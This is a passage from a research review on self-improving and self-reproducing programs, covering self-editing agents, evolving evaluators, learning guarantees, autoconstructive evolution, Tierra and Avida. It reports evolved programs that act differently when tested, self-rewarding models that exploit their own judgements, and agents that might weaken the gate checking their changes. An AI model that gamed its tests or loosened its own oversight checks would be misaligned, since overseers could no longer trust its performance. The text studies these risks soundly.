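Their version of the robot experiment in *Hyperagents* better isolates the effect of changing the task. Programs design rewards for walking during the search and for jumping in the final test. One version of the search kept the walking task the same, while the other put a growing obstacle in the robot's path. The average jumping score was 0.365 with the changing task and 0.306 with the fixed one. All five searches with the changing task produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five with the fixed task. This suggests that a fixed task can limit what a program learns, though each version was run only five times and the changing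 one used about 11% more computation.

### Judging the judges

Iacob and colleagues also evolved programs that write scientific papers, and submitted the papers to four automatic reviewers. At similar cost, the reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers from the new system and 21.8% of those from a search with a fixed evaluator. One of the reviewers came from the new system. Without that reviewer, the averages are about 42% and 26%, so the new system's lead doesn't depend on it.

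But one reviewer accepted 86% of the papers by the best writer from the full run, while another accepted 5%. A program can therefore look excellent or almost useless depending on the fixed test used to score it.

The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search also accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To correct this kind of bias, the new system collected AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. It found a reviewer that accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the real decisions in its test set. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, which can't be confirmed here because no human reviewed the AI-written ones.

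Results for mathematical proofs were weaker. Evolving the grader and keeping it fixed gave the same average mark, 3.73 out of 7, at similar cost. A longer search reached 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.4.

Evaluators that evolve still need a fixed standard. The labels used to choose the best evaluator and the basic rule for replacing one both stay the same. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the labels alone may limit how good the evaluators become. They added the collected papers as a further source of pressure, but people chose that goal too.

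### Choosing parents and tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran a preliminary trial in which the program could also edit the rule for choosing parents. The search first chose parents at random, then used the rule from the newest agent in the archive. The table shows the average test score on paper review and robot reward design over five runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Rule for choosing parents | Score |
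|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Written by people | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, so the trial shows only that an editable rule can work. In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of a well-known method that adds a bonus for neglected candidates:

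priority = score + c√(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1))

N is the total number of children in the archive, n is the number the candidate already has, and c sets the size of the bonus. If N is 40 and c is 1, a candidate with no children gets a bonus of 1.93 and one with nine children gets 0.61.

Later rules added bonuses for diversity and recent versions, and explored more when progress stalled. Zhang and colleagues think this complexity made the rules too sensitive. Another difficulty is probably that an agent's score doesn't depend on how well it chooses parents for others, so the search does little to favour agents that choose well.

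The task set can also change through self-play, which Chen, Wang and Qu define as a model creating its own tasks or opponents. For example, one copy of a model might invent programming puzzles while another tries to solve them, with no starting data beyond the original model. As the solver improves, the first copy can invent harder puzzles.

A self-improving program still needs some way to check whether its answers are right. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu find that training on self-generated data works when answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse when they aren't. Models that reward themselves can learn to exploit their own judgements. A program that never runs out of tasks may therefore still stop improving because it can't tell good answers from bad ones. Nearly all the papers in the survey measure improvement against a fixed outside standard.

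### Are hand-written loops too rigid?

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that hand-written improvement loops are too rigid. According to *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025), Liu and van der Schaar hold that truly self-improving agents may need to learn how to manage their own learning, instead of relying only on an outer loop to optimize them.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instructions failed outside coding, which supports this argument, but the hand-customised version came close to the fully editable system. The hand-written rule for choosing parents also scored highest in the trial above. Rigid loops seem to limit a system most when its designers can't foresee what it will have to learn.

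Keeping some parts fixed is also useful, because without a fixed measure we couldn't tell open-ended growth from endless change. If version 10 scores 70% on one test and version 20 scores 65% on another, we can't tell which is better. The Red Queen Gödel Machine deletes old results for this reason. It can identify the best coder of a whole run because the benchmark's tests never change, but it can identify the best paper writer only within each epoch. To compare writers from different epochs, Iacob and colleagues had to use judges that stayed the same.

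### A limit on learning guarantees

Wang, Dorchen and Jin give a mathematical reason to limit self-modification. They study agents that learn to predict labels from examples, and measure flexibility with the standard VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For example, a predictor might label each point on a line by whether a polynomial of degree d is positive or negative there. Such predictors can label any d + 1 distinct points in every way, so their VC dimension is d + 1.

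Suppose an agent raises the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves the fit to the examples it has. Each increase looks useful, but at a high enough degree the agent can fit any set of labels, including random ones. A good fit is then little evidence that the agent will do well on new examples.

The theorem concerns distribution-free PAC learnability. A family is learnable in this sense if some learner, given enough examples, will probably get close to the lowest error possible within that family. The number of examples needed may depend on how close and how probable the result must be, but not on the distribution they come from.

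Let G be the set of all predictors that the agent can reach by following its own rule for self-modification. The theorem says that the guarantee survives if and only if there is a finite number K such that

VC(G) ≤ K

The proof applies a classical result to G. A finite VC dimension limits how many examples the learner needs. If the VC dimension is infinite, for any number of examples there is some distribution for which that number isn't enough.

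The main assumptions are these:

- All examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the training examples are independent of those used for validation.
- The loss lies between 0 and 1. In the theorem itself, each prediction is simply right or wrong.
- The agent changes one aspect of itself at a time, unless the analysis covers everything it could reach by combining changes.
- The agent runs on hardware equivalent to an ordinary computer, and the theorem counts examples, not computing time.

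The bound must apply to everything the agent could reach, not just to each version separately. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move between all such families can reach every predictor.

If the family has infinite VC dimension, no learning procedure can restore the guarantee, so changing the update rule doesn't help. When the dimension is finite, the agent can change its update rule and keep the guarantee as long as it still finds the predictor that best fits its training data.

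An agent outside the theorem's bound may still keep improving. The guarantee covers every possible distribution, including very unfavourable ones, and an agent may learn well on the tasks it actually meets. The theorem assumes a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover agents whose tasks change as they learn.

Satisfying the condition may not help much in practice either. A deterministic program with at most one megabyte of editable files has a finite number of possible versions, so its VC dimension is finite. But the standard bound on that dimension, the base-2 logarithm of the number of versions, is about eight million, which is too large to give a useful guarantee for an agent tested on a few hundred tasks.

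Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a rule for accepting changes, called Two-Gate, that keeps the guarantee. A change must keep the agent within a family of limited VC dimension, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data. It must also reduce the validation error by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for chance differences between validation and true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ.

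This takes a lot of data. Apart from a constant factor, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If K is 10, δ is 0.05 and the constant is 1, 1,000 examples give an ε of about 0.11. The measured error would have to fall by more than 22 percentage points before the agent could accept a change. With 100,000 examples, the threshold would be just over 2 points.

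Two-Gate also limits growth. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes. Further growth requires a larger family, which needs more data to support the guarantee.

An agent might also try to weaken the gate, since that would let it accept more changes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore require that the gate either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the same limit on VC dimension. Something must then check the changes to the gate too, which creates a regress that they don't claim to have fully solved.

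## What happens when programs must carry their own means of reproduction?

The self-editing agents described so far write the changes to their successors, but code written by their designers handles reproduction. That code chooses a parent, copies the parent's files and stores the child, so an agent with no code for copying itself can still leave descendants. In ordinary genetic programming, which evolves programs to solve a given task, the designers' code also makes the changes. It mutates a program by altering instructions at random, or crosses two programs by combining parts of both.

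Some researchers have moved these jobs into the evolving programs. Each program then needs instructions for producing a child as well as for solving the task. A program that solves the task perfectly but can't produce a child leaves no descendants.

A program that builds its own children also controls how they differ from it. This is the simplest form of control over its own improvement, because the program doesn't have to read a score, analyse its own code or predict which change will help. Suppose program A changes one of its 100 instructions at random in each child, while program B changes 50. A's children will usually still work and B's usually won't, so if the two programs are equally good at the task, A will leave more descendants, and they will inherit its way of making children. Selection can therefore improve how programs vary their children, even though neither program assesses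 its changes.

Copying and varying are separate abilities, and most self-copying programs can only copy. Tierra, a virtual computer, started with a handwritten program that copied itself, and random mutations supplied the variation. In Avida, a similar platform, programs can include their own procedures for varying offspring. But *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) reports that these programs generally make exact copies, which an outside process then mutates. Researchers had rarely seen Avida programs vary their own offspring, and never with a significant effect on evolution.

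According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), even programs that carry their own means of reproduction mainly copy a description of themselves and rely on the host system to build something from it.

### Programs that build their own children

In *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language*, Spector and Robinson (2002) gave programs control of variation as well. In what they called autoconstructive evolution, each program contains its own method for producing and varying offspring, and that method can change from parent to child.

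The programming language Push keeps each type of data on a separate stack, a pile from which instructions take the top items. The program 2, 3, "multiply integers", 4.1, 5.2, "add decimals" leaves 6 on the integer stack and 9.3 on the decimal stack. An instruction does nothing if its stack has too few items, so random mixtures of instructions still run. Code is also a type of data with its own stack, so a program can put a copy of its code there, delete a piece of the copy, insert a random instruction, and leave the result as a child.

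Pushpop, the original system, started from random programs with no handwritten ancestor. While working on the task, each program produced a potential child for every test case, and the programs that won contests on performance passed children to the next generation. *Evolving Evolutionary Algorithms using Linear Genetic Programming* (2021) quotes Spector and Robinson's conclusion that under most conditions the population quickly became able to reproduce and soon afterwards improved in fitness. But Pushpop could solve only simple problems, such as finding the formula 5x² + x − 2 from examples.

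*Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (Spector, 2010) traced how the method of reproduction changed in one successful lineage in AutoPush, a later system. The task was to find the formula x³ − 2x² − x. An early ancestor made each child by adding one random instruction to the front of its own code. Six generations later, a descendant made children by splitting its code into two parts and adding a random instruction to each. The solution appeared in the next generation and inherited the new method. This shows that the method can evolve, but not that the new one was better, since the solution might have appeared just as soon with the old one.

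### Why the designers banned exact copies

Autoconstructive systems have always restricted how programs can reproduce. If a fairly good program starts making only exact copies of itself, it avoids the failures that come with variation, and its copies soon fill the population. Evolution then stops because the copies can't produce anything new.

Pushpop and its successors discard exact copies or replace them with random programs. The designers could instead restart evolution by mutating the copies from outside, but programs would then gain nothing from having their own methods of variation, so selection would not favor better methods.

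A program can get round this ban by making trivial changes. AutoPush therefore also blocked births in lineages that had improved too little, or whose children always differed from their parents by the same amount. AutoDoG, the system that Spector and colleagues built in 2016, applies a stricter test to every new program:

1. The system runs the program several times, using it as both parents, to produce temporary children.
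2. These children must differ from the program and from each other, and some must differ from the program by different amounts.
3. If the program fails, the system replaces it with a random one.
4. If the random program fails too, an empty program takes its place.

The test rewards variation among a program's children, but even if a program passes, its children may all use the same method of variation. Spector and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't guarantee changes in the method.

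These rules count against the idea that selection will maintain self-improvement without help. Pushpop gives some evidence on the other side. Its rules banned exact copies but allowed near-copies, and the populations that adapted still had more species and larger differences between parents and children than near-copying would produce. Selection can therefore favour more variation than the rules require, at least once those rules exclude exact copying.

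### Comparison with ordinary genetic programming

AutoDoG was the first of these systems to solve a fairly hard programming problem. The evolved program had to print a string with every space replaced by a line break, and count the characters that aren't spaces. AutoDoG succeeded in about 5–10% of runs, compared with about 50% for the best ordinary genetic programming at the time.

Spector and colleagues compared one successful ordinary run with one successful autoconstructive run, counting the edits needed to turn each parent into its child. In the ordinary run, the counts stayed below about 200. In the autoconstructive run, half were below 20, but some reached nearly 2,500, and they formed clusters that appeared, drifted and died out. The clusters presumably correspond to different methods of reproduction. The designers' rule preserved variation in this run and also supplied an ancestor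 of the solution. In generation 91, a program failed the variation test, so the system added a random program, and the solution descended from it.

A year later, the results were much closer to those of ordinary genetic programming. Spector and Moscovici (2017), in *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution*, report success on the same problem in 75% of 20 runs within 300 generations. They describe this as rivalling ordinary genetic programming, whose success rate they put at up to about 95%. But if the autoconstructive system's true success rate were 95%, it would succeed in 15 or fewer of 20 runs only about once in 400 experiments, so it had probably not caught up with the best ordinary version.

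Part of the improvement also came from people. The 2016 programs had to build their methods mostly from small operations, such as deleting or duplicating a gene (one instruction with its markers). The 2017 programs could use ready-made operations that mutate or cross whole genomes, much like those in ordinary genetic programming, though they still chose which operations to use and how often. The 2017 system also favoured younger lineages when choosing parents.

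Its other new feature was random deletion, which Spector and Moscovici call entropy. After a program builds a child, the system deletes each of the child's genes with probability 0.1. A lineage that only copied itself would keep about 12% of its original length after 20 generations, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. To survive, programs have to add new material themselves, because the system never adds any.

Spector and Moscovici's best evidence for autoconstruction comes from a problem about finding the differences between two strings. Ordinary genetic programming had not solved it despite many attempts, while autoconstruction with the ready-made operations and random deletion produced three solutions. The first program to solve it added genes to its children at a rate of about 0.092, which nobody had set by hand. At that rate, a 100-gene program would grow to about 109 genes and shrink to about 98 after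 the deletions, so its length would stay nearly constant. But Spector and Moscovici don't report how many runs the three solutions took, and the pressure to keep replacing genes might have helped even with a human-written mutation method.

### Programs that rewrite themselves as they run

Self-modifying Cartesian genetic programming lets a program change itself, but the designers' code handles reproduction. *Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Miller, 2014) explains both this method and the ordinary one, in which a program is a network of nodes that each apply a function to the program's inputs or to the results of earlier nodes. The self-modifying version adds functions that duplicate, move, delete or rewire nodes.

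The system makes a working copy of the inherited program and runs it. When the copy triggers a self-modifying function, the system adds it to a list of pending changes. The system makes those changes at the end of the run, then runs the altered program and repeats the cycle. Children inherit the original program, not the altered copy, so the process is more like an embryo's growth than like reproduction. Evolution acts on both the program and its instructions for growth.

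Self-modification is useful when the solution has to grow with the problem. An even-parity program checks whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. An ordinary Cartesian program has a fixed number of inputs, so it can't handle strings of every length. A self-modifying program can start with two bits and grow as the string gets longer, for example by duplicating the part that handles one bit. Researchers tested such programs on strings of up to 22 bits during evolution, and could prove that some solutions work for any length. Harding, Miller and Banzhaf also found difficult parity problems easier to solve with self-modification than with the ordinary method or one that reuses groups of nodes (*Self modifying Cartesian Genetic Programming*, 2009).

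On a biological classification problem with a fixed number of inputs, Miller says only that self-modification did no worse, so its clear advantage is on problems that need a growing program. Comparisons on other problems can also mislead, because the number of available nodes strongly affects the search. Miller notes that an earlier comparison of the ordinary method with the one that reuses groups of nodes did not equalize this number. Doing so is even harder for programs that can duplicate their own nodes.

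One evolved program calculates pi, and its tenth version is correct to 2,048 digits. Its accuracy provably keeps increasing, but every version does the same job, so this is not open-ended growth in the sense of producing new abilities. The program can get better at modifying itself only through the mutations that the designers' code makes between generations. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) call for deeper self-modification, in which systems also change the rules that govern how their rules can change.

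### Reproduction from random bytes

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started without any program that could reproduce. They filled a simulated world with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a simple processor. The world has 32 niches, each with the task of calculating a different polynomial, such as 2n or n³ + n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs for the harder tasks need loops that add repeatedly.

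Each round, or epoch, works as follows:

1. Every program has a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced at random.
2. The system pairs programs up. In 95% of cases the partner is a neighbour, and in the rest it comes from anywhere in the world.
3. The system tests the first program of each pair on three inputs between 0 and 15. If it fails, the pair interacts with a probability of 0.3. If it passes, the probability is close to 1, minus a small penalty for each step the program took.
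4. When a pair interacts, the system joins the two programs into one 64-byte block, runs it from the beginning for up to 512 instructions, and splits the result back into two programs.

A program spreads only if its own instructions write it over its partner, because the procedure itself does not copy programs. A correct answer only gives a program more chances to interact. Over a million epochs, programs consistently emerged that could both copy themselves and solve tasks.

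The earliest successful copiers used a long chain of instruction pairs. Each pair loaded two bytes and pushed them into the partner's memory. Copying the whole program this way took up all 32 of its bytes and left no room for task-solving code. As these copiers spread, they overwrote programs that solved tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell.

Later, a more compact copier took over. It used LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory once the program has set the addresses. The shortest version that Cicala and colleagues tested needs four bytes, leaving 28 for other work. The number of solved tasks then recovered and grew.

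Compact copiers are also more robust. If the copying code takes up four of a program's 32 bytes, a random change has a 12.5% chance of hitting it, while a copier that fills the whole program has no spare bytes. This gives LDIR an advantage even without tasks. When Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, LDIR still took over, but more slowly. Every selected pair interacted in that run, so the delay wasn't caused by fewer chances to reproduce. The tasks had sped up the takeover because only compact copiers had room to solve them.

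A less expected effect of the penalty for extra steps was that some programs evolved to behave differently when tested, although nobody rewarded them for detecting a test. One part of the processor's memory holds the input during a test but always holds zero during an interaction. These programs check it and skip the copying code when it isn't zero. This saves 32 to 46 steps, which raises the probability of interacting by two or three percentage points at the standard penalty.

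### Removing the block-copy instructions

To check whether these results depended on LDIR, Cicala and colleagues disabled it and two related instructions. They left LDD enabled, which copies a single byte, so a copier that uses it needs its own loop. The LDD copier they tested for robustness is 11 bytes long.

LDD copiers consistently evolved and replaced the early copiers, but much more slowly than LDIR copiers had. Without tasks, the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs. A program's means of reproduction can therefore keep improving when the easiest route is no longer available, but the pressure to solve tasks mattered much more here than before.

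The programs started as random bytes in a language that already lacked these instructions, so no established population lost them. The experiment shows that evolution could find another way to copy, but not that programs that had come to depend on LDIR could recover if they lost it.

### Making reproduction automatic

In their other removal experiment, Cicala and colleagues had the system do the copying instead of the programs. Whenever a pair interacted, the system overwrote the second program with an exact copy of the first. The tasks, niches and rules for interacting stayed the same. The system also discarded any changes that programs made to themselves during tests, so random mutation became the only source of inherited change.

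The table shows the share of runs that solved each kind of task within a million epochs, with 2,000 runs of each system.

| Type of task | Programs copy themselves | The system copies them |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, such as 2n | Large majority | Large majority |
| Quadratic, such as n² + n | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
| Cubic, such as n³ | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Programs did much better on the harder tasks when the system copied them automatically. Cicala and colleagues attribute this to exact copying and to having the whole program free for the task. Exact copying may matter more for the quadratic tasks, because one evolved program for n² + n takes only eight bytes when the system does the copying, and would fit easily beside a four-byte copier. When programs copy themselves, one bad byte can disrupt the copying and damage the child in several other places.

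The self-copying system had more varied evolutionary histories. Cicala and colleagues labelled each program with the last solved niche from which its lineage had received material. With automatic copying, the solution to a given task usually came by way of the same earlier task in most runs, while with self-copying it came by way of several. They measured this spread as entropy, which is zero if every solution has the same source and two bits if four sources are equally common. The spread was wider with self-copying at every mutation rate they tried, so a higher rate of random change doesn't explain it.

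However, the labels don't show where the useful code came from. In the self-copying system, a newcomer could take over a niche because it copied itself well, even if its task-solving code was useless there. The niche's later solution would still carry the newcomer's label. Some of the variety may therefore reflect the spread of good copiers rather than different ways of building a solution.

### Is control over variation worth its cost?

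Both systems needed a good mix of tasks. When Cicala and colleagues cut the niches off from each other, self-copying programs solved nothing harder than the linear tasks. Neither giving one task the entire population, 32 times as many programs as a niche holds, nor giving partial credit for nearly correct answers helped. Programs reached the harder polynomials by adapting solutions from other niches, where the polynomials were easier. In a larger world with 64 niches, one program evolved to calculate n⁶ + n² + n in 32 bytes. Much of the growth in this experiment therefore came from the arrangement of tasks, which the researchers had fixed.

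The change from bulky to compact copiers is still evidence that an evolvable means of reproduction can matter. If the researchers had hard-wired the early copying method and made every program carry it, programs would have had no space left for solving tasks. But the method they hard-wired was exact and took up no space, and it beat everything that evolved. As with the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine, a program's control over its own improvement seems to help most when the fixed alternative is poor.

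The result with automatic copying is weaker evidence against self-controlled variation than it looks, because the programs in this world had little control over their own variation. LDIR copies all 32 bytes unchanged, and most of the dominant copiers that Cicala and colleagues inspected took their code from a single parent. Outside mutation supplied much of the variation, as in Avida, which is also why evolution could continue without a ban on exact copies. The experiment mainly measures the disadvantage of making programs carry their own copying code. Autoconstructive evolution is a closer test of self-controlled variation. Its programs did worse than the best ordinary method on one problem but solved another, which that method had not solved.

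In the experiments so far, the wider choice of routes brought no advantage in solving tasks, but it might help if the usual route were unavailable. Cicala and colleagues could test this by removing the most common intermediate task for each hard polynomial from both systems. If self-copying programs then lost less of their success than the others, the variety would have a practical use.

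## Can selection strip out the capacity to improve?

The designers of autoconstructive systems banned exact copies because they expected such copies to take over. Selection can also wear away the capacity to improve more gradually, in four ways:

1. A function that a program no longer uses decays, because selection doesn't remove the versions in which it is broken.
2. A function that takes up space, time or energy disappears, because versions without it reproduce faster.
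3. Versions that score well now displace versions whose descendants would have done better.
4. A solution that each individual once had to learn becomes inherited, so the ability to learn it is no longer needed.

Most of the evidence concerns copying code, mutation rates and learning, which are only analogies for self-improvement. Researchers have seen AI agents lose the ability to edit themselves, as some child agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did, but bad edits caused those losses, and selection removed the affected agents.

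### Functions that fall out of use

Suppose a function no longer affects how many descendants a program leaves, and each generation has a 1% chance of breaking it for good. About 37% of lineages would still have a working version after 100 generations, and fewer than 1% would after 500.

Laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* showed this kind of decay, getting worse at living in other environments as they adapted to one. According to *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, the main cause was a build-up of harmful mutations rather than any advantage from losing the unused abilities. The damage was severe in strains with high mutation rates.

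For a self-editing agent, the risk of losing the capacity to improve depends on which of its self-editing skills its tasks also use. An agent that can no longer edit files will quickly score badly on a coding benchmark. But in a search that selected only on benchmark scores, a tool used only for self-editing, like the record reader in SelfSearch, could break without lowering any agent's score. Unlike random mutation, an improver could repair the damage deliberately, but it would have to detect the damage first.

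### Tierra's parasites

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes programs that lost the code they needed to reproduce. In Tierra, the ancestor is 80 instructions long, and its descendants share a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. A program can't overwrite its neighbours, but it can run their code.

The ancestor finds its own parts by searching for short marker patterns. It locates the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its size, and reserves that much memory for a child. It then calls its copying procedure, which has its own marker. A one-bit mutation turns the copying procedure's marker into the end marker. The mutant measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its child has no copying procedure.

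The child can't reproduce on its own, but when it searches for the missing marker, it may find a neighbour's and use the neighbour's procedure to copy itself. It is also 44% shorter than the ancestor, which gives it an advantage when the system favours small programs.

These parasites still need hosts that have kept the copying code, so a function can disappear from many individuals without disappearing from the population. When hosts become scarce, more of the parasites' searches for the code fail. The system counts failed searches as errors and deletes programs with many errors sooner, so the parasites die off and the hosts recover. Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Some programs later evolved a defence. When a parasite ran their copying code, it copied them instead of itself. These programs drove the parasites to extinction and could still reproduce alone.

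Reproduction failed completely in two of Ray's long runs, after programs had become about ten times longer while the mutation rate stayed the same. Ray usually set the rate at one copying error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so an 80-instruction program averages 0.03 to 0.08 errors per copy, and a 1,000-instruction program averages 0.4 to 1. In one of the two runs, the last programs able to reproduce had only sterile offspring. So mutation can destroy even a function that every program needs, if it causes damage faster than selection can remove it.

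Ray observed programs in Tierra that had lost the ability to reproduce on their own, but Tierra's programs had no method of improving themselves to lose. The equivalent in AI would be an agent that dropped its own improver and relied on another agent's.

### Mutation rates that settle too low

In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), Clune, Misevic and colleagues tested whether selection would produce the mutation rate that is best in the long run. They used Avida, where programs run faster for each rewarded logic function they can perform. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions each.

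They first kept the mutation rate fixed throughout each run of about 15,000 generations, and tried 15 rates from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation. The best rate was about 4.6. In other runs, each program inherited its parent's mutation rate, often with a small random change. The table shows the average final fitness over 50 runs, relative to the ancestor's.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness (power of ten) |
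|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.6 | 14.45 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

The evolving rates settled far below the best rate, 4.6, wherever they started. In populations that began at 10, the rate fell right past 4.6.

A high mutation rate harms a population immediately and benefits it only later. At 4.6 mutations per copy, fewer than 1% of children are exact copies of their parent, and most changes that have any effect are harmful. In the runs with fixed rates, the lowest rate produced the fittest populations for the first 50 generations, and the best long-term rate did so only after about 230.

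Clune and colleagues then had programs with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs that never mutated won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations, because they eliminated their rivals before the rivals' advantage could appear.

Selection doesn't always push mutation rates too low. In Avida, a program often has to get worse before it can reach a better design, which biologists picture as crossing a valley between two peaks of fitness. To test whether these valleys kept mutation rates too low, Clune and colleagues built a simpler world in which fitness depended only on how many of a program's ten instructions were of one type. Every 300 generations, the environment switched between rewarding and penalizing that type. With no valley or a narrow one, the evolved mutation rates came close to the best fixed rate.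 With wider valleys, the best rate rose but the evolved rates fell, ending up orders of magnitude too low.

Lineages with lower mutation rates could take over because improvements took time to appear. In one set of contests, lineages with the best mutation rate for a given valley competed against lineages with a quarter of that rate. The low-rate lineage took over in 24 of 250 contests. When the researchers started a single member of the high-rate lineage on the far side of the valley, so that it didn't have to wait, the low-rate lineage never took over. The chance of about 10% matters because every change of season brings another wait, and a lower mutation rate makes the next wait longer.

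This doesn't necessarily contradict the proof by Lu and colleagues that selection favours a greater ability to improve whenever more than one individual survives each generation, because that ability has no drawback in their model. In Avida, programs with high mutation rates have more offspring damaged by mutations.

Among the experiments on programs without language models, this one comes closest to showing a loss of self-improvement, because the programs inherited their capacity to vary and selection reduced it. However, a mutation rate controls only how often changes occur, whereas a better improver can raise the share of changes that are useful. The result therefore applies best to improvers whose edits often fail.

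### High-mutation strains in Lenski's experiment

Bacteria provide evidence on the other side. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* descended from a single strain, which have since evolved under the same conditions for more than 73,000 generations. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) reports that six of the 12 evolved much higher mutation rates. The first mutations it links to these rates appeared after 1,250 generations in one population and after 34,750 in another.

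The high mutation rates probably spread alongside helpful mutations, which biologists call hitch-hiking, rather than because they were useful in themselves. These bacteria reproduce without sex, so each cell passes on its whole genome. A strain with faulty DNA repair, known as a mutator, has a better chance of being the first to get a very helpful mutation. When that mutation takes over the population, the faulty repair gene spreads with it. *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* adds that the mutator can take over before its harmful mutations accumulate.

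Mutation rates later fell in three of the six populations, and a fourth showed a slight change. One of the three had become a mutator when a repair gene gained an extra copy of a short repeated sequence. The gene later returned to its original form, and by generation 42,250 the restored gene had taken over the population. The population's mutation rate fell back to roughly its starting level.

Theory predicts such a fall. According to *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*, selection comes to favour lower mutation rates as a population adapts, because fewer helpful mutations remain but harmful ones keep arriving. The rate may also fall when selection acts on something else. *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli* describes a strain that was missing part of a repair gene. Within 1,500 generations, it produced variants with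 mutation rates more than 35 times lower, although the gene was still damaged. The paper suggests that these variants had evolved ways to limit DNA-damaging molecules, which raised their fitness and, as a side effect, lowered their mutation rate.

The mutator and Avida results conflict less than they first appear to. In Avida populations that started with a low mutation rate, the rate also rose for a while before it settled. In both cases, a higher mutation rate can spread while large improvements are easy to find, and selection turns against it as they get harder to find. The same may be true of self-editing in an agent. Early edits, such as adding a tool for replacing single lines, help quickly, but later edits may not help enough to make up for the children they break.

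### Learned solutions that become inherited

Learning can help evolution find a solution and then become unnecessary. Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) showed this with a simulated neural network that has 20 possible connections. The network helps an individual only if all 20 are set correctly. A separate gene for each connection sets it correctly, sets it incorrectly or leaves it undecided.

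Each individual gets up to 1,000 learning trials. In each trial, it sets its undecided connections at random, and it stops if all 20 connections are right. It can't pass on the settings it learned, so its offspring inherit the undecided genes and must learn the settings themselves.

The population has 1,000 members. At the start, a quarter of their genes are right, a quarter are wrong and half are undecided. If an individual succeeds on trial i, its fitness is

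F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

Fitness ranges from 1, for an individual that never succeeds, to 20, for one born with all 20 connections right. The table shows the expected fitness that Harvey (1993) calculated in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* for an individual with no wrong genes.

| Undecided genes | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
| 9 | 11.65 |
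| 10 | 7.87 |
| 15 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 1.01 |

Without learning, only one combination of genes in about a million is better than the rest, so selection can't favour any combination over another until that one appears by chance. Hinton and Nowlan's simulations never solved the problem without learning. With learning, an individual that has ten right genes and ten undecided ones has nearly eight times the expected fitness of one with a wrong gene, so wrong genes soon disappear. Selection then favours individuals with less left to learn, because going from ten undecided genes to nine raises expected fitness from 7.87 to 11.65.

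Once a gene has fixed a connection, the individual can't learn a different setting, even if one would later be better.

But some learning persisted. Hinton and Nowlan noted that selection put little pressure on the genes to fix the last few connections, because individuals could learn them in a few trials. Harvey repeated the simulation 20 times and found that 6% to 20% of genes were still undecided after 500 generations. In 19 of the 20 runs, at least one gene was undecided in every member of the population.

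Harvey attributes this to hitch-hiking followed by genetic drift, which is random change in how common a gene is. The first individual to succeed has so many descendants that, typically within ten generations, at least half of all genes in the population come from it. Its undecided genes spread along with its right ones. From then on, having one undecided gene instead of none lowers fitness by only 0.2%, too little for selection to reliably outweigh chance in a population of 1,000. Learning therefore survived because selection against it was so weak, not because the population still needed it.

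*No Pain, No Gain* (Mayley, 1996) compared populations that could learn without penalty with populations in which an individual lost half a point of fitness if it used learning. Individuals had 20 genes, each either right or wrong, and could correct one wrong setting by learning. Both kinds of population reached the best score. At the end, about 85% of individuals still relied on learning when there was no penalty, compared with only about 10% when there was one. Those 10% were mostly new mutants that had just lost a right gene.

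An ability can persist despite a fitness penalty if evolution has no easy way to replace it. In another version, a small change in behaviour required a large change in the genes. Small mutations therefore couldn't make the learned behaviour innate, and nearly all individuals kept learning despite the penalty.

The individuals in Mayley's experiment stopped using learning but kept the ability to learn, because the experiment gave it to everyone. If a program's learning code could mutate, it could decay once it was no longer used. Self-editing agents could reach that point much faster than a species, since an agent can write what it has learned directly into its own instructions.

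### When the environment keeps changing

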